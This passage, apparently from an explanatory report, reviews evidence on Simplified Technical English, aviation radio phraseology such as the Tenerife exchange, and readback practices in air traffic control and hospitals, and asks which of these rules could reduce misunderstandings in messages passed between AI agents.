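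*Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (Chervak, Drury and Ouellette, 1996) reports the largest test, which measured how well 175 working aircraft maintenance technicians understood workcards, the sheets that describe a maintenance job. There were 16 workcards, two for each combination of difficulty (easy or difficult), language (ordinary or Simplified English) and layout (standard or revised). Different technicians read different versions, so nobody could carry over an answer. Technicians understood the Simplified English cards significantly better, particularly when the cards were difficult or the readers were non-native speakers. The layout made no difference.

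People can understand the instructions on a card and still make mistakes doing the job. Chervak and Drury's *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (2002) tested experienced and inexperienced participants on an easy and a difficult task on a small combustion engine. They worked from the original instructions, a Simplified English version or a hybrid of the two. Participants made the fewest errors with Simplified English and the most with the hybrid. This suggests that giving agents a few rules from a controlled language and leaving the rest free could cause errors, though the study tested only one hybrid and doesn't show that every mixture does harm.

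Other studies found no significant gain. Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (1998) tested 41 electronics students from 21 countries, none of them native English speakers, on a procedure written in either Simplified or ordinary English. The Simplified English group tended to do better, and weaker readers seemed to benefit more, but the overall difference was not significant. A study with about 20 people in each group would detect a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations about four times in five, and smaller differences less often, so this result can't rule out a useful gain.

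Jahchan and colleagues also report no significant gain in two other studies. Eckert's 1997 dissertation tested non-native speakers training as aviation technicians. Chervak's 1996 thesis was about performing a maintenance procedure, so it may describe the same experiment as the 2002 article, which did report fewer errors. In 2012 Temnikova tested a different controlled language, designed for crisis management, and found gains for some texts but not overall. None of the studies in the review found that a controlled language made readers significantly faster.

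### Why difficult documents gained more

Rewriting a short, easy procedure more clearly can't raise comprehension scores much, because nearly everyone already understands it. Difficult procedures make readers keep several conditions in mind at once, so they have less attention left to work out an unclear phrase.

Readers' knowledge of a subject can hide problems in the wording. In *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) tested ten rules one at a time with 55 French nuclear engineers and 34 people from outside the industry. All participants read nuclear and cooking instructions with the same sentence structures, in versions that broke or followed a rule. They kept a three-digit number in mind as they read, to make them rely on the wording, and then judged a statement about the sentence.

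Writing conditions in an explicit "if" and "otherwise" form didn't help the engineers with nuclear instructions, apparently because they knew what the procedure had to mean. The same change helped everyone with cooking instructions, where this knowledge was no use. A test with experts in their own field can therefore miss an ambiguity that would mislead a newcomer.

Avoiding negations, writing quantities in numerals, and using a standard form such as "5 or more" for limits all helped both groups with both kinds of instruction. Neither a limit of 25 words per sentence nor putting the condition first made a measurable difference to accuracy, though Simplified Technical English has both rules. Replacing pronouns with nouns also had no effect, but this was a weak test because each sentence stood alone and had only one noun the pronoun could refer to. The test did not cover ambiguous pronouns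 like the "it" in the planner's sentence.

These explanations don't fit every result. In Chervak and Drury's engine experiment, Simplified English helped experienced and inexperienced participants about equally, and it helped about as much with the easy task as with the difficult one. The link between difficulty and benefit was found in reading tests, and it may be weaker when people have to carry out the instructions.

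### Short alerts and split sentences

A message can also be too short. In a 1976 study described by Jahchan and colleagues, Simpson had pilots respond to warnings in synthesized speech. Some warnings had only two words, such as "fuel low", while others put the same words into a sentence, such as "The fuel pressure is low". Pilots responded about a second sooner to the sentences, even though these took longer to play. They also recognized the key words about 20% more often. A parallel study by Hart found that sentences seemed to require less attention.

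Simpson concluded that the surrounding grammar narrowed down what the key words could mean. The pilots also said that the extra words gave them more time to understand the important ones. The extra time is an advantage only in speech, because an agent receives a written message all at once. But grammar could also make messages between agents clearer, since "M-7 check Ana" may be a report or an order. Simpson's result is evidence against assuming that the shortest message is the clearest, but not against Simplified Technical English, which forbids writers to drop words and would allow the longer warning.

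Dividing a text into short sentences can weaken its cohesion, the links that connect one part to another. *From Tradition to Innovation?* (Wang and Friginal, 2025) examines 8.2 million words of maintenance manuals for two generations of one airliner, but its evidence for this loss of cohesion comes from ten pairs of sentences. The paper concludes that the newer manuals are more cohesive, though its tables and text disagree about which generation had more of several features. The corpus also can't show what the Simplified English standard changed, because most of the older text dates from after its introduction.

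For the pairs, Wang and Friginal took sentences from the manuals, edited one feature and scored both versions with a readability program, without testing them on people. One original sentence was an instruction for mechanics who expected a hard freeze and also expected the tires to freeze to the ground. The edited version repeated the instruction, once for a hard freeze and once for frozen tires. It scored 68 percentile points higher for simple grammar but 54 points lower for links between verbs.

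The edit also changed the meaning of the instruction, which is a more serious problem than the score. The original applies only if both things are likely, but the edited version applies if either one is. The original has 22 words, which is over the limit for an instruction, so a writer following the rule would have a reason to split it this way. A safer revision would put both conditions in a list and state that both must be true.

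In another pair, Wang and Friginal removed "that" from two phrases, including "check that the … locks are installed", and the score for links between nouns and ideas fell by 72 points. This supports the standard's requirement to keep the word.

Other simplifications drop content. Jahchan and colleagues criticize a plain-English campaign for turning a sentence about "high-quality learning environments" into one about good schools. The new sentence is easier to read, but it leaves out universities, tutoring and learning at home. In a handoff between agents, this omission would be an encoding loss.

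### How far this applies to language models

The experiments with people are weak evidence about agents. The gains came mostly from readers who had trouble with English or with a long procedure. Current language models can handle the vocabulary and follow ordinary sentences longer than 25 words, so they can't be assumed to gain as much. Rules that remove a second plausible meaning have a better chance of helping models, because even a fluent reader can't tell which of two sensible meanings the sender intended. Martel and colleagues' result with the engineers suggests a similar risk for models, which may guess correctly in a familiar kind of project and wrongly in an unusual one. None of the experiments passed a text through several readers, so they can't show whether controlled English reduces drift.

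Attempto's fixed readings don't depend on human psychology, so they carry over in full, but only to a receiver that applies the rules.

The closest test of a controlled language with models like today's concerns prompts written by people. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNL-P, which divides a prompt into marked sections for the model's role, constraints, variables and steps. Each step is a numbered command that can store its result under a name for later steps to use. A checking tool can then find errors such as a value of the wrong type. But the text of a command is still free English, so the tool would accept an ambiguous command such as "check the migration with Ben".

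In Xing and colleagues' comparisons, models did about as well with CNL-P as with ordinary prompts, although they conclude that CNL-P improves models' responses. Part of the evaluation rates the prompts themselves on qualities such as modularity and readability, but those ratings don't show whether a model carried out the right task. The clearer advantage of CNL-P is that a program can check a prompt before anyone uses it.

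Models can also do the simplifying. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) had models rewrite English texts before translation. In one example, this made a sentence easier to translate but changed its meaning. The original describes a ship that steamed to Vietnam via Hawaii and other ports and anchored in the Saigon River. A direct translation into German garbled the river into "Saigon shipping". After a model simplified the sentence, the translation kept the river, but the ship now started from Hawaii, which had only been a stop, and merely reached its destination.

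Some targeted rewriting does make models misread messages less often. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether receiving models could identify the task a message asked for. For example, "Who designed this building?" asks for a person's name, not a profession. The receiver chose between the intended task, a similar one and "none of these or unclear". Before sending a message, the system predicted which features of the wording were likely to cause errors, such as not stating the expected output. Another model wrote up to four new versions, a separate check rejected any that changed the task, and the system sent the version with the lowest predicted risk.

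Finding out what receivers got wrong and repairing the messages reduced errors by 44% compared with the original messages and by 40% compared with a generic rewrite, which implies that the generic rewrite alone reduced errors by only about 7%. Most of the gain came from a repair that helped every receiver. This is encouraging for fixed rules, because a shared language can't adapt to each reader. But the test measured which description a model chose from a list, in a separate call from the task itself, and seeing the options may change how a model reads a message.

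A much narrower language can save a lot of text. *GenCoord* (2026) tested agents in a simulated environment where each had information the others lacked. With a small model (0.8 billion parameters), a short command language reduced the traffic between agents by 92.8% compared with a natural-language protocol. JSON and free-form text each took about 3.4 times as many output tokens as the commands. In the reliability test, the agents succeeded in all 128 groups of tasks with every message format. The commands were evidently expressive enough for these tasks, but because the agents never failed in any format, the test can't show whether the commands prevented misunderstandings.

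## Fixed phrases and short messages on the aviation radio

Pilots and air traffic controllers use ready-made phrases, called phraseology, for most routine matters. They fill in only the aircraft, the place and the numbers, whereas a writer using Simplified Technical English composes every sentence. Unlike a mechanic, who can reread an instruction, a pilot hears it once, over a noisy radio and often while doing something else, so some of the radio rules prevent mishearing and forgetting. Others prevent double meanings, and only these have an obvious use for agents that exchange text.

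### How phraseology works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the worldwide standard, and national authorities publish manuals that expand on it and sometimes change it. In the United States, a controller tells a flight to climb to 12,000 feet by saying "American Ten, climb and maintain one two thousand". The call sign, usually an airline's name and a flight number, comes first so that crews sharing a frequency know which of them has to act.

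Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, call the fixed words of a phrase its anchors. An anchor identifies what a number is for, like a field name in a schema. Without one, 240 could be a compass heading, a speed in knots or a flight level (an altitude in hundreds of feet). Said (2011), in *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study*, reports a survey of 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Some pilots warned that "turn to zero five zero", without the word "heading", could sound like permission to change to flight level 050.

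Controllers pronounce most numbers digit by digit, so 310 knots becomes "three one zero". Nine becomes "niner", and every letter has its own word, so a controller spells the waypoint COBAD as "charlie oscar bravo alfa delta". The phrases also leave out some small words that are easily misheard. "Descend and maintain" has no "to" before the altitude, because "to" sounds like "two". Before an accident in Southeast Asia, a controller cleared a crew to descend "two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The pilot read back "four zero zero" and flew down to 400 feet.

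Steven Cushing's *Pilot–Air Traffic Control Communications* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1995) describes accidents involving reserved words, which have a single meaning on the radio. "Hold", for example, always means to stop what you are doing, although in ordinary English it can also mean to continue, as in "hold your course". In 1981, a controller at Santa Ana, California, told an airliner to break off its landing because another was about to take off. The captain told the copilot to ask whether they could "hold", meaning continue. Cushing partly blames the word for the crash that followed, which injured 34 people. But the copilot evidently understood the captain, because he asked the tower "Can we land". The case shows that pilots can easily fall back on ordinary English, but it's weak evidence that anyone misunderstood the word.

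### The radio exchange at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people in what is still the deadliest aviation accident. According to the US aviation regulator's account, the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a bomb at another airport had diverted so many aircraft to Tenerife that they blocked the taxiway. The two 747s, KLM flight 4805 and Pan Am flight 1736, therefore had to taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft went first and turned around at the far end, while the Pan Am aircraft followed with instructions to leave by an exit on the way. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower.

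An aircraft in KLM's position needs both a route clearance, which states where to fly after departure, and a takeoff clearance, which allows it to take off. The KLM copilot told the tower that the flight was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance that began "you are cleared to the Papa beacon" and included a "right turn after takeoff". The copilot repeated the route and added "we're now at takeoff".

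The controller answered "Okay" and, about two seconds later, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." At the same moment, the Pan Am crew transmitted that they were still on the runway, and the overlap caused a three- to four-second whistle in the KLM cockpit. The next exchange came through clearly. The controller asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am agreed. KLM's flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was still on the runway, and the captain emphatically said it was not. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

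Four expressions in the exchange had more than one plausible reading.

| Words | Speaker | Probable meaning | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you are cleared" | Controller | You may fly this route later | You may take off |
| "we're now at takeoff" | KLM copilot | We are taking off | We are in position to take off |
| "Okay" | Controller | I understand that you are in position | I agree to your takeoff |
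| "third to your left" | Controller | Exit C-3 | Exit C-4, if the count starts later |

Cushing suggests that the copilot carried a Dutch construction into English, since Dutch expresses "taking off" with an equivalent of "at" and the plain verb. This is plausible, but his meaning wasn't obvious even to Dutch listeners. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first heard the tower's recording together, hardly anyone realized that the aircraft was taking off.

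The phrase "at takeoff" can't have caused the takeoff, because the captain had released the brakes several seconds earlier, about a second and a half after the copilot began to repeat the route. A clearer phrase might have alerted the controller sooner. "You are cleared" came before the captain released the brakes, so it could have misled him, and NOVA's annotated transcript, *The Final Eight Minutes*, suggests that it did. The Spanish investigators thought the controller's "Okay" was incorrect but irrelevant, because the aircraft was already moving.

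When the Pan Am crew asked for confirmation of "third", the controller counted "one, two, three". This confirmed the number but not which exit to count from, and the crew passed C-3. The exits had names, and the KLM crew had used two of them on the radio a few minutes earlier. The investigators said that the Pan Am crew should have asked whether the controller meant C-3 or C-4. They didn't give this mistake much weight, because Pan Am never claimed to have left the runway.

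The Spanish investigation found that language was only a contributing factor. The fundamental cause was that the KLM captain took off without clearance, didn't obey the instruction to stand by, didn't stop when Pan Am reported that it was on the runway, and dismissed the engineer's question. The investigators thought the captain's great prestige may also have kept the other two crew members from objecting further. Better phrases could have removed the ambiguities, but the crew would still have been under pressure to leave, because the weather was getting worse and a new Dutch law exposed captains to prosecution if their crews exceeded the permitted working hours.

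### How "take-off" became a reserved word

The investigators recommended that controllers leave the word "take-off" out of route clearances and allow some time between the route clearance and the takeoff clearance. Today, controllers say "take-off" only to clear an aircraft for takeoff or to cancel that clearance. At other times they say "departure". The Tenerife controller would now have to say "after departure", and a waiting crew would report "ready for departure".

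When a word is reserved for one use, not hearing it is also informative. A crew that hasn't heard "cleared for take-off" knows that it has no permission, however many other clearances it has received. This works only if nobody uses the word for anything else or gives permission with a different phrase. One pilot in the IATA survey complained of hearing "clear to go" at American airports. But overall, the pilots said non-standard wording affected takeoff and landing clearances least.

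A reserved word can't help a crew that hears what it expects to hear. In May 1995, a Lufthansa Airbus took off from London Heathrow without clearance, the sixth such incident at a major British airport since 1990. The crew had lined up on the runway, watched the aircraft ahead leave, and expected the next instruction to be takeoff clearance.

### How length affects readbacks

Pilots normally repeat a clearance so that the controller can catch mistakes. These readbacks also let researchers see what the pilots took in. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight American control centres. In 3,576 clearances, there were 27 communication errors, nearly all of them readbacks with a wrong number, direction or place.

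Cardosi also counted the elements in each clearance, meaning the separate pieces of information that a pilot could get wrong. "Fly heading 090" has one element, and "turn left heading 090" has two, because the pilot could turn the wrong way. Clearances with five or more elements were 4% of the total but had 26% of the errors. The shorter ones were 96% of the total and had the other 74%, so the relative error rate was

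$$\frac{26/4}{74/96} \approx 8.4$$

Cardosi's detailed breakdown puts the share of long clearances closer to 5%, which lowers the ratio to about seven.

Part of this difference arises because a long clearance contains more that can go wrong. Dividing each error rate by the number of elements removes that effect. The last column of the table shows the result, calculated from Cardosi's figures with an average of 5.7 elements taken for the longest group.

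| Elements | Share of clearances | Errors | Errors per clearance | Errors per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 7 | 0.4% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 30% | 7 | 0.65% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 11% | 3 | 0.7% | 0.23% |
| 4 | 6% | 3 | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| 5 or more | about 5% | 7 | about 4% | about 0.7% |

The risk of error per element hardly changes up to four elements, then roughly doubles. Splitting a clearance into shorter messages prevents errors only if this risk rises with message length, because the pilot has to take in the same elements either way. The evidence that it rises is weak. At the rate for shorter clearances, the long ones would have produced about three errors instead of seven, and chance could explain much of that difference. Cardosi recommended at most four elements in a clearance that the pilot doesn't expect.

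One exchange suggests how numbers interfere with each other in memory. A controller began to give a heading, corrected it to 180, and went on to a route and an altitude of 12,000 feet. The pilot read back a heading of 120, apparently mixing up the heading and the altitude.

In 2006, Prinzo and colleagues studied 51 hours of tape from five centres and measured the length and complexity of messages separately. Length was the number of topics, such as altitude, speed or radio frequency, and complexity was a score with one point for each digit and each anchor. A new radio frequency therefore counts as one topic but scores six or seven points.

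Of the 3,799 readbacks, 67.4% left something out but contained nothing wrong, and 4.0% contained wrong information. More complex messages led to more omissions but not to significantly more wrong information, while messages with more topics led to more of both. This could mean that pilots handle many digits about one subject better than several subjects at once. But in simple correlations across all the readbacks, wrong information was weakly linked to both complexity (0.11) and number of topics (0.14), so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

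Most of the omissions were harmless. In almost 98% of the readbacks with an omission, the pilot dropped only anchors, such as the word "point" in a radio frequency. Complex messages contain more anchors to drop, so the scoring accounts for some of the link between complexity and omissions.

Prinzo and colleagues advise controllers to cover no more than three topics in a message. Only about 1.5% of the messages in their recordings had three or more, and the study is inconsistent about whether wrong readbacks increased with the second topic or only with the third. The limit is therefore based at least as much on earlier memory research as on the recordings.

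The error rates in the two studies can't be compared directly. Cardosi counts "contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" as one or two elements, but Prinzo and colleagues give it six points. They also count slang such as "nineteen zip" for "one one niner point zero" as an error, even when the pilot has the right frequency. Their tapes come from busy periods with many international flights, while Cardosi's also cover moderate traffic.

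The apparent rise from under 1% in 1993 to 4% in 2006 therefore doesn't show that pilots got worse. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) used a definition close to Cardosi's on ten hours of tape from 2016. It found nine errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions, or 0.77%, almost the same as the 0.76% found in 1993. Eight of the nine were wrong radio frequencies.

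### Ambiguity, mishearing and messages never sent

Readback studies miss almost all ambiguity. The KLM copilot at Tenerife read back the route correctly, so a researcher comparing the numbers would have found no error. Incident reports are a better source of messages that people heard correctly but misunderstood.

Grayson and Billings sorted 6,527 such reports that pilots and controllers had sent to NASA's safety reporting system. According to figures Cushing reproduces from their 1981 study, they classed 529 reports, or 8%, as ambiguous phraseology. Similar-sounding names or numbers accounted for 71, digits in the wrong order for 85, and garbled messages for 171, together 5%. By far the largest group, 1,991 reports or 31%, concerned messages that nobody sent. Another 710 concerned messages that came too early or too late.

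Missing messages seem to have been a bigger problem than wording, but these figures depend on the analysts' judgment. Grayson and Billings counted a message as missing whenever sending it would have broken the chain of events, which makes that group large. They may have undercounted ambiguity, because the 792 reports under "other inaccuracies in content" include conflicting interpretations. The reports also leave out problems that nobody noticed.

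Wording problems are more prominent in the IATA survey. Of the pilots who answered, 44% said they encountered non-standard phraseology at least once per flight. In addition, 1,044 respondents commented on practices that create a threat. Of these comments, 27% mentioned non-standard or ambiguous phraseology, 14% confusion of "to" with "two" or "for" with "four", 11% local languages, which stop foreign crews from following what nearby aircraft are doing, and 5% fast speech. The survey was about non-standard phraseology, so it probably drew more complaints about wording than a neutral one would have. Most deviations must also be harmless if they occur on so many flights.

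A further 23% of the comments concerned published limits on altitude and speed along standard departure and arrival routes. When a controller assigns a new altitude, these limits remain in force in some countries but lapse in others, so a pilot and a controller can both use the approved words and still disagree about what the aircraft should do. A dictionary of phrases can prevent this only if it also lists what each phrase cancels.

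None of these sources can establish how much trouble ambiguity causes. The tapes mostly show mishearing and forgetting, the incident reports include only what people noticed, and the survey covers what annoys respondents.

### The missing comparison with free speech

The error rate on the tapes was below 1%, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that is due to standard phraseology. Nearly all the speakers used standard phrases most of the time. They were also trained professionals who knew roughly what to expect, so their training and the routine content could explain the low rate too.

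Cardosi found non-standard phraseology in three of the 27 errors and no sign that it had caused any of them. But Cardosi didn't count how often pilots used non-standard phraseology without an error. If they used it in about one exchange in nine, chance alone would produce about three cases in 27, but if they used it in only one in a hundred, three cases would suggest that it is linked to errors.

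One experiment did compare different wordings of the same content. *Say Again?*, Judith Bürki-Cohen's account of it, notes that there was no direct evidence for controllers' belief that pilots remember grouped numbers ("seventeen thousand") better than separate digits ("one seven thousand"). According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Investigate the Role of Memory* (1998), twenty-four airline pilots listened to recorded clearances with three, four or five items. The numbers were given digit by digit, grouped, or in a restated form, with some numbers given both ways. The pilots had to read each clearance back and set the values on a mock control panel, without taking notes.

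Grouping the numbers didn't help overall. For altimeter settings, which pilots need to measure altitude, errors and requests to repeat reached 13.6% with grouped numbers at one level of complexity. Restating the numbers seemed to help. Bürki-Cohen concluded that controllers should say numbers twice where useful and put at most three in a clearance.

This experiment is better evidence on wording than the tapes, but it concerns only how people say numbers. The experiment's recordings were also clear and not too fast, so they didn't test whether reading out single digits makes numbers easier to understand in a noisy cockpit, which was the original reason for doing it. The experiment also had no group that received the same instructions in ordinary English. Neither it nor the tape studies can show how many misunderstandings phraseology prevents.

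### Which rules could help agents that write

Air traffic control has been moving some messages from speech to text through a system called data link, which lets a controller send a written clearance to the cockpit. Lennertz and colleagues expected this to remove problems with accents, fast speech and blocked transmissions, and to let pilots reread a clearance instead of remembering it. They noted that a pilot could still misread a message and a controller could still send the wrong one.

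In the IATA survey, 13% of pilots reported specific problems with data link. The most common were free-text messages, unknown abbreviations and non-standard wording. Pilots also complained that clearances were ambiguous when they applied only from a certain time or place. On some aircraft, these conditions appeared on the second page of the display, and some pilots accepted a clearance before reading it. Changing from speech to text therefore doesn't remove ambiguity, even among people trained in the same phraseology.

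Agents that exchange text gain nothing from "niner" or from spelling words aloud, and "to" doesn't look like "two" on a page. The limits of three topics or four elements are also poor guides for them. Prinzo and colleagues justify their limit with research on human memory, in which words fade within about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them, but a written message stays in an agent's context. An agent may still overlook part of a long message, though experiments with pilots can't show at what length that starts to happen.

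Reserved words are more promising because they don't depend on hearing. In the migration example, the planner and the scheduler could agree to write "roll back" only when ordering a rollback or cancelling that order, and to write "recovery" when discussing the plan. The scheduler could then read "Ana is ready for the recovery" without taking it as permission to start. A program could easily find every use of the reserved phrase, though it couldn't always tell whether the planner was giving an order. Every agent in the chain would also need to follow the rule, since a later agent that changed "recovery" back to "roll back" for variety would make a remark look like an order.

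Anchors and fixed names are also useful in messages between agents. A bare "240" is as ambiguous in text as it is on the radio, and an agent that calls something "the third migration" creates the same difficulty as the third exit at Tenerife. The name "M-7" avoids this difficulty if both agents have the same list of migrations.

Restating a number could help agents for a different reason than it helps pilots. "Thursday, 10 December 2026" gives the day in two ways, so if an agent miscopies one, a program can detect the mismatch. The program can't tell which is wrong, but the receiver then has a specific reason to ask.

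## Repeating a message back and asking for clarification

Requiring the receiver to repeat each message restricts the exchange but leaves the wording free. The planner could still write its sentence about Ana and Ben in any English it liked, but the scheduler would have to repeat the message (the readback) before acting on it. The planner would compare the readback with what it meant and send a correction if they differed. The scheduler should read back the correction too, since it can misread that as well.

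The weak step is the sender's comparison of the readback with the original message. If the sender doesn't notice that the readback is wrong, which is called a hearback error, the receiver is likely to take the sender's silence as confirmation.

### How much slips through

Let $p$ be the chance of a misunderstanding that shows in the readback, and $d$ the chance that the sender notices it. The chance that such a misunderstanding survives the check is

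$$p(1-d)$$

Recordings of air traffic control give very different values for $d$. On Cardosi's tapes from en route centres, controllers missed 3 of 27 wrong readbacks. Cardosi also cites a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of 42 hours of approach control, which handles aircraft near airports. Controllers in that study repaired only about half of the errors. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) reports the lowest rate. Pilots made 723 errors in reading back messages from approach and departure controllers, who left 665 of them (92%) uncorrected.

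The table applies these rates to a chain of agents with $p$ = 2%, the loss per hop in the earlier example. It assumes that the readback reveals every misunderstanding and that every correction works.

| Source of the detection rate | Errors missed | Slips through per hop | Facts intact after 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | 11% | 0.22% | 96% |
| Morrow, Lee and Rodvold | about 50% | 1.0% | 82% |
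| Prinzo and colleagues | 92% | 1.84% | 69% |
| No readback | – | 2.0% | 67% |

Depending on $d$, then, readbacks could make a long chain fairly reliable or hardly help at all.

### Why controllers leave errors uncorrected

Prinzo and colleagues compared each readback with the official phraseology, so the 92% is not the share of dangerous mistakes that controllers overlooked. For example, a pilot who answered "turn left heading two one zero" with only "two one zero" had made an error. Almost two thirds of the errors were omissions, and controllers corrected only 8 of these 461. When pilots read back a wrong number, controllers corrected 38 of 128, or 30%. A more lenient standard would have lowered the share of faulty readbacks from 6% to 1.3%.

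Controllers also let some errors pass on purpose. According to Prinzo and colleagues, observers commonly hear controllers whisper "close enough". Controllers can see on their screens whether an aircraft is doing what they asked, and every correction takes up radio time. The tapes show only which errors controllers corrected, so controllers may have noticed more. Controllers corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies but only 6 of 32 wrong headings, perhaps because a pilot on the wrong frequency usually has to come back and ask again.

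Even so, a miss rate of 70% for wrong numbers is far above the 11% on Cardosi's tapes. Prinzo and colleagues recorded only busy periods, which may explain part of the gap. Cardosi's sample is also so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 29%.

One of Cardosi's three cases shows how a controller can listen to a readback and still miss an error. The controller told a crew to keep to 200 knots and gave them an altimeter setting. The pilot read back 300 knots and a wrong setting. The controller corrected the setting, which came last, but not the speed.

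The sender also has to check who is answering. In 29 exchanges on Cardosi's tapes, the controller and the pilot used different call signs, and they cleared up only 39% of these mismatches. None of the 29 seems to have involved a second aircraft, but Prinzo and colleagues found four cases in which the wrong aircraft accepted a message. In one, the pilot changed frequency before the controller could object. A readback between agents should therefore name the agent that is taking the job.

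Most errors missed on the radio do no harm. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated that at American control towers about one hearback error (a wrong readback that the controller misses) in 163,000 leads to an unauthorized aircraft on a runway. They assumed one readback error per hour on every tower frequency, day and night, which probably overstates the number of errors and so understates the risk from each. AI agents may have less protection from missed errors, because a sender often can't watch what the receiver does next.

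### Readbacks in hospitals

Medicine borrowed the practice from aviation. *Learning from aviation safety* (Stahel, 2008) quotes a rule for 2009 from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The rule requires anyone who takes an order or a critical test result by telephone to write it down and read it back.

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested such a rule at three healthcare organizations. In 822 calls from laboratories, readbacks exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers corrected. The readback averaged 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for every error caught. The 3.5% corresponds to $pd$, the rate of errors that callers noticed, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

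Repeating something may also help the receiver to retain it. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) describes 88 filmed simulations of emergencies in which nurses or assistants who knew about the patient called in an anaesthetist who did not. Anaesthetists were more likely to know a piece of information if they had read it back. But they chose what to read back, so they may have repeated information they had already taken in.

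Surgical staff are more confident than this evidence warrants. In *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012) surveyed 92 people at a Denver hospital. Of these, 84% agreed that readbacks would significantly reduce errors in spoken communication, and 62% named lack of time as a barrier. At that point the hospital used readbacks only for critical test results, and the survey did not measure errors.

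Stahel cites an analysis of malpractice claims in which 85% of the harmful events linked to communication breakdowns in surgery involved speech and only 4% involved writing. Surgical teams mostly talk, though, so these figures don't show that writing is safer. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the American agency for healthcare quality, recommends repeating messages back partly because people misread or overlook texts and emails.

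### Echoes, restatements and intended actions

A pilot's readback comes from memory, so it shows what the pilot heard. But an agent can copy a message word for word from its context without deciding what it means. The table shows four ways the scheduler might reply to the planner's original sentence.

| Scheduler's reply | What the planner learns |
|---|---|
| "Received." | The message arrived. |
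| "Ana should check the migration with Ben before Friday and roll it back if it fails." | The wording arrived intact. |
| "Ana and Ben verify the migration together by Thursday night. If the copying program reports an error, Ana restores the old database." | The scheduler thinks "it fails" refers to the copying program. |
| "I am booking Ana and Ben for Thursday from 2 to 4 p.m. If the copying program reports an error, Ana restores the old database at 5 p.m." | The scheduler has also taken the message as an order to book their time. |

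The scheduler's echo in the second row is perfect, but it still misunderstands "it". The restatement exposes the misunderstanding, so the planner can add that missing records also count as a failure. But the restatement would read the same if the scheduler believed that somebody had already arranged everything. Only the intended action shows what the scheduler is about to do. It can also help the planner notice something it left out. For example, a planner that sees a rollback at 5 p.m. may remember that the payroll program is running then.

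*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) recommends that pilots reply "Climbing to 230" rather than "Roger, 230", because the first reply shows that the pilot took the number for an altitude. Such a reply must also be unambiguous. At Tenerife, the KLM crew reported what it was doing with the words "we're now at takeoff", which the controller could interpret differently.

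A restatement is most useful when the receiver produces it from what it will act on. In an example from *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a user said that a blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes. A small model translated this into a machine-readable formula using $\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}$, which requires the blind to be closed at some point within 300 seconds. When the formula was translated back into English, the user saw the mistake and explained it, and the model replaced $\mathbf{F}$ with $\mathbf{G}$, which means "throughout". Repeating the user's original sentence would not have revealed the error. Likewise, the scheduler should restate the booking it has drafted, not the message it received.

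*GenCoord* builds a similar check into its dialogue protocol. The two agents discuss the work in free language, and then one of them proposes a list of tasks for each agent, written between fixed markers. The other can accept it or submit a matching proposal. Accepting is like answering "roger", while a matching proposal shows that the second agent has the same plan.

A restatement is harder to check than an echo. A program can compare an echo with the original, but a restatement is meant to use different words, so the sender has to decide which differences matter. Chen and colleagues met this problem when they planned a program to warn controllers of wrong readbacks. In 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at New York's JFK airport, pilots often changed the order of an instruction or left out something obvious, such as the direction of the only sensible turn. The controllers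 had good reason to accept these readbacks, and a program that flagged every one would be a nuisance.

A restatement raises $p$, because more misunderstandings show, but probably lowers $d$. If $m$ is the chance of any misunderstanding, $m - pd$ is the chance that one remains after the check, so a check with a worse detection rate can still be better. As an invented example, suppose $m$ is 2%. If an echo reveals a tenth of the misunderstandings and a program catches all of those, 1.8% remains. If a restatement reveals eight tenths and the sender notices only half of those, 1.2% remains.

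### When the sender is wrong

If the planner writes M-6 where the plan has M-7, the scheduler reads back M-6 and the readback matches the message. In Zeng's chains, where a planted false name usually survived to the end, readbacks would have confirmed the name at every hop. The planner can catch such a mistake only by comparing the readback with the plan.

People often fail to repeat a message back or to check the repetition. Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports of incidents in which pilots and controllers misunderstood each other. In 47% of the errors, the controller failed to correct a wrong readback, and in 25% there was no readback. In another 18%, the controller didn't notice their own mistake when the pilot accurately read it back, or didn't correct a pilot who wrongly stated what they intended to do. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often each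 error happens.

### Whether agents ask when they should

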